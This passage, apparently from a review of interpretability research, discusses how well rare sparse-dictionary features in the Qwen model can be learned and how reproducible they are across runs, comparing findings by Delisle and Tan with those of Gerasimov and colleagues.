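The amount of training data also limits how well rare features can be learned. In 5 million tokens, a feature that occurs once per million tokens appears about five times. Delisle and Tan's training procedure draws these five examples about 80 times in total, but the repeats add no new contexts. Their sharing rates also provide little information about such rare features, because the rates only include features that are active on more than about 0.09% of tokens. In Qwen, about 5,100 of 14,336 features passed this threshold,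 and about 7,600 did when Delisle and Tan removed PC1 first. This increase doesn't show that the additional features represent anything rare.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that features that recur across runs carry most of the information that matters for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features have little individual effect and respond mostly to rare surface patterns in the text. Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility across all features. The inversion they reported affects mainly the very top of the ranking, so the two papers conflict less than they seem to.

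Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features reflect low-dimensional subspaces that recur across runs, though each run divides them differently. A rare property could therefore be present in every dictionary without having a stable feature of its own.

A rare feature can have a small average effect and still matter where it occurs. Averaging ablation damage only over the tokens where a feature is active would be fairer to rare features. But it would also favour the tiles, whose ablation damage falls on few tokens, unless one removed PC1 first.
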